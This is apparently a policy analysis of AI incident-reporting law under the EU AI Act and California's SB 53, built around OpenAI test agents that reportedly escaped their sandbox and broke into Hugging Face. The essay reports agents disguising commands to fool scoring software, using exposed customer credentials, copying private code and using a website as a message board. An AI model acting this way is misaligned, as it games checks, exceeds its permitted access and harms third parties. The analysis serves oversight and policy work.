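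When an agent starts copying files that it should not touch, nobody knows whether it is following a hidden instruction or acting on its own. Finding out may take weeks, and the answer could change which document applies. The existing guidance also predates capable agents, and the workshop participants warned that ordinary monitoring may miss both prompt injection and unauthorised actions. Operators would do best to use the October practices for shutdown and evidence in both cases and determine the cause later. The definition allows this, but the agencies could have recommended it outright.

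The critic is largely right about victims. The practices do give outsiders a channel for reporting an agent's behaviour and a promise of notification with timelines and transcripts. But a victim can use the channel only if it knows whose agent attacked it, and a laboratory can notify victims only after it notices the incident. OpenAI discovered its agents' role a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. Faster notification would therefore depend mostly on better monitoring under the third practice.

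The TechRadar article also criticises the practices for saying too little about agents' identities. NIST's identity tenets, which had been published by then, partly fill this gap, because an agent with its own credentials is easier to trace. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face used login details that its customers had exposed on the internet, so Hugging Face's servers would have treated them as customers, whatever identity OpenAI had given them.

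NIST plans to revise its incident-response handbook, which could provide the advice Hugging Face needed on how to recognise an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents, how to contain it within hours, and which AI tools would read the evidence without refusing. MeriTalk reports that the agency also wants to set up a community where responders exchange lessons and rehearse incidents, and to revise its guidance on keeping logs. Participants had warned that agents may act faster than human responders can react, so outside organisations will need much of the advice before an attack begins.

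## Laws, enforcement and incident reporting

NIST's advice is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act and laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The attack on Hugging Face was the first difficult case under these laws. A California official told legislators that OpenAI did not have to report it, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's rules apply to an accident during a test.

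### Two articles of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or protects critical infrastructure, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Providers must make these systems appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, and security means resisting outsiders who try to change the system's behaviour, for instance by poisoning its training data or feeding it inputs designed to cause mistakes. A CV-screening model that obeys an instruction hidden in a CV could therefore breach Article 15, but the article probably wouldn't cover an ordinary email assistant that leaks salary records. Article 15 doesn't specify how many attacks a system must withstand, so technical standards will have to do so.

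Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, reduce the large-scale risks they find, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. They must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

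A voluntary Code of Practice turns these duties into more specific steps. Companies that sign it write down which risks they would accept, test each model before release, usually with help from outside evaluators, and protect the model's weights from theft, including by their own staff. The Code also replaces "undue delay" with deadlines for a first report. A company must report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they meet the Act's requirements.

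The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) and *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (The Brussels Times) give the Act's dates from August 2026 onwards.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers, including Article 55 |
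| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's power to enforce those duties, and rules on labelling AI content |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Most high-risk rules, including Article 15 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will not apply to providers of CV-screening systems for another year. Article 55 was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the AI Office could not yet enforce it.

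### The AI Office starts asking questions

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. An article on Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

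The AI Office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model after release. It sent separate requests about copyright to more than 30 companies.

If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. It can also test a model itself, order changes or restrict the model's sale in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny, a law firm.

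In October the Commission took up the summer's break-ins. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* adds that the Commission had found no breach of the Act and imposed no penalty.

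By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. These are sensible questions, but the answers come from the companies under investigation. Uuk also describes an open letter asking EU leaders to build the EU's own capacity to check such answers.

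### The Hugging Face attack under state law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. All three require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). California's law, in effect since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or less if people are in imminent danger, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July, so any report under that law would have been due by 4 August.

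The definition has four categories, and an incident needs to fit only one.

| Category | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, which leads to death or injury | No death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Nowhere near this scale |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
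| A frontier model deceives its developer in order to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring | Disputed |

The first three categories don't apply because they require actual harm. The fourth doesn't require harm, but an incident must meet all of its elements.

The model must first have used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found that some agents had disguised their commands, mostly to fool the scoring software. A court would have to decide whether fooling a developer's software counts as deceiving the developer.

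The purpose of the deception must also have been to "subvert the controls or monitoring" of the developer. The agents got past OpenAI's controls, but by exploiting flaws in a package store, which involved little deception. Their faked commands targeted a check on their test answers, and a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that scoring is neither a control nor monitoring in the sense the law intends.

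The deception must have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes this to exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. Their reading fits the words better, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking and did not require agents to deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

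Finally, the incident must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, because the attack hurt nobody, did little financial damage and fell far short of a disaster with 50 deaths. Someone could reply that the incident is still relevant to the risk of a much larger attack, because hundreds of agents organised themselves to break into a company. The law doesn't define how large an increase must be to count as "material".

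On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. METR published its findings about the disguised commands later that month. Snow's conclusion may still be right, but the state reached it without some of the most relevant evidence, which a report might have supplied. According to Arnold and Llerena, the main flaw in the definition is that a developer often has to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the law requires a report, although the government is supposed to use the reports to decide what needs investigating.

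A report would have given the state little information anyway. Arnold and Llerena say existing laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. California keeps the reports out of public records and publishes only an anonymous yearly summary, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

The office's spokesperson defends the high threshold, saying that SB 53 is "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". It is reasonable to exclude incidents such as a stolen laptop, from which the state would learn nothing about AI. But the state could learn about as much from this attack as from any incident without casualties. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. California's attorney general has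 since begun investigating the attack.

### The same attack under EU law

The EU defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four results (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). Two of them clearly don't apply here. Nobody died or suffered serious harm to their health. The attack also caused no "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, because Hugging Face shut the agents out within days, and few people would call its library of AI models critical infrastructure.

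The third result, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, is probably the best fit. The EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, and the agents used Hugging Face customers' login details and made the company's servers reveal private data. Whether this was an infringement depends on whose data the agents reached and what it contained.

The last is serious harm to property or the environment. The agents copied some of Hugging Face's private code, but the Act does not specify whether copying code harms property or how much harm is "serious". DLA Piper notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined.

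The Code of Practice offers a clearer route, because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately. OpenAI told the Commission about the attack before making it public on 21 July, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. That was well within the Code's five-day deadline. But the five days start only when a company learns of a breach, so Anthropic could report in July a break-in that happened in April and still be on time.

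OpenAI could also have argued that the Act didn't apply at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions, so some lawyers think it doesn't cover the summer's incidents. A Commission official told reporters that the AI Office won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face.

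The official's position is sensible, since an exemption for testing presumably assumes the test stays contained. But the position makes a developer's duties depend on where its escaped agents happen to go. The exemption is also a weaker defence for the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the attack, but that developers may not have to report future incidents. Suppose, for example, that an unreleased model escapes from a test, breaks into an American manufacturer with no European customers and copies its designs. No European's personal data is involved, the harm to property is debatable, and the EU market is unaffected. The developer could plausibly decide that EU law requires no report, although the model's behaviour would be just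 as worrying as it was in July.

OpenAI already seems to read the duty narrowly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that it filed no formal report about two other incidents. In one, its agents used a German-language website as a message board. In the other, according to independent researchers, its agents targeted RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI says the agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. The Commission knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had learned less than a formal report would have provided.

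*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticised draft EU guidelines on high-risk systems for assuming that one system causes one event, when an incident can involve many agents. If investigators judged each agent in the Hugging Face attack separately, they might find few serious incidents. The Commission has time to fix the guidelines because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules.

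### Proposals for better reporting

As recently as July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The first laws were bound to have gaps, and critics largely agree on what those gaps are.

Most proposals would lower the threshold for reporting. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking, or expose a security failure. The attack on Hugging Face meets all of these criteria, and a developer could apply them without first deciding what its agents had intended. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research institute GovAI, would add near misses.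 The voluntary federal practices of October already include near misses, so they cover the summer's events better than any binding American law does.

A near-miss rule might have given officials a warning in May or June, but only if OpenAI's staff had recognised what they were seeing. Developers with poor monitoring also have less to report under a duty that covers only known incidents. GovAI's brief therefore recommends that laws specify which records developers must keep and make it easier to trace an agent to its owner.

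Both proposals would cover models before release. Developers usually have more capable models than the public does, and they sometimes run them with fewer safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their own use of such models. But those summaries cover a developer's assessment of what might happen, so a developer that does little assessment will have little to report. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum requirements for the assessments.

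Legislators also cannot predict which incidents will matter in two years' time. California's Department of Technology can advise the legislature on which companies SB 53 should cover, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but only the legislature can change the law. After the attack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It made the request on or shortly before 24 August, a week before the legislative session ended. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency update the definitions within narrow limits set by law. That would be faster, but developers would be less certain about what they must report.

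GovAI's brief also calls for independent investigations of the worst incidents, and for developers to plan fixes and share what they learned. In 2026 Illinois passed the first US law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). SB 53 has no such requirement, so outsiders in California need the developer's permission to investigate. METR could examine the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI allowed it to, and Mission Local reports that its team agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had responded.

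*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, and government bodies then check the results. The current definition fails to serve that purpose because it excluded the most instructive incident of the law's first year. The report itself says that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

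### Burden and confidentiality

A reporting threshold can also be too low. In AISI's hacking tests, GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 14.1 per cent of its runs. At that rate, a developer that did 100,000 such runs a year and had to report every violation would file about 14,100 reports, or 56 every working day. Officials could not read them all, and they might miss a report of the next attack on a real company among thousands about models trying to look up an answer.

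Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to reduce the burden of incident reporting. Developers could report minor events in regular batches and send immediate notice only of the most serious ones. During an emergency, a short notice would be enough until staff had dealt with the problem. These measures would remove most of the burden, but a developer may favour itself when deciding which events are minor. A regulator could check by asking to see a random sample of the events classed as minor.

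Detailed incident reports raise confidentiality problems because they may reveal trade secrets or describe a security flaw that other attackers could use. They may also become evidence in a lawsuit. According to act legal, the EU tries to reassure companies by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. GovAI's brief proposes testing "safe harbour" arrangements, which would protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly.

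Secrecy also has drawbacks. California's yearly summary leaves out companies' names, but it covers so few companies that readers could often guess them, and the missing detail makes the summary less useful to other developers. Arnold and Llerena also object that some state laws stop officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of models. A state emergency office has little expertise in advanced AI, and the federal government would have to deal with any threat to national security. They recommend sharing reports with federal agencies and allies, and publishing whatever is safe. Hugging Face's early public account supports the case for publication, because it let outside experts examine the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

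### Washington

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order discouraging states from regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes the order as a threat to California's SB 53. In late September 2026, leading AI executives met Trump to endorse a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The White House's framework does not include public incident reporting. In November, Bloomberg reported that Trump told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation" but accepted that AI's "bad elements" need careful management.

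A federal law that overrode state laws without requiring reports would leave Americans with less information than they get now. SB 53 allows a better outcome, because California can accept reports made under a federal standard in place of its own. For now, there is only voluntary guidance at the federal level.

The bills in Congress go much further than reporting. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. The earlier Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers put advanced models through a government testing programme before release. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that a federal institute should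 regulate reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI blames for much of its agents' behaviour.

Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times article. Casar wants the next Congress to ban AI that builds better AI, a narrower measure than the September bill. A reporting law would probably get more support than any ban, since OpenAI itself has asked California for stronger rules, but Trump could veto either.
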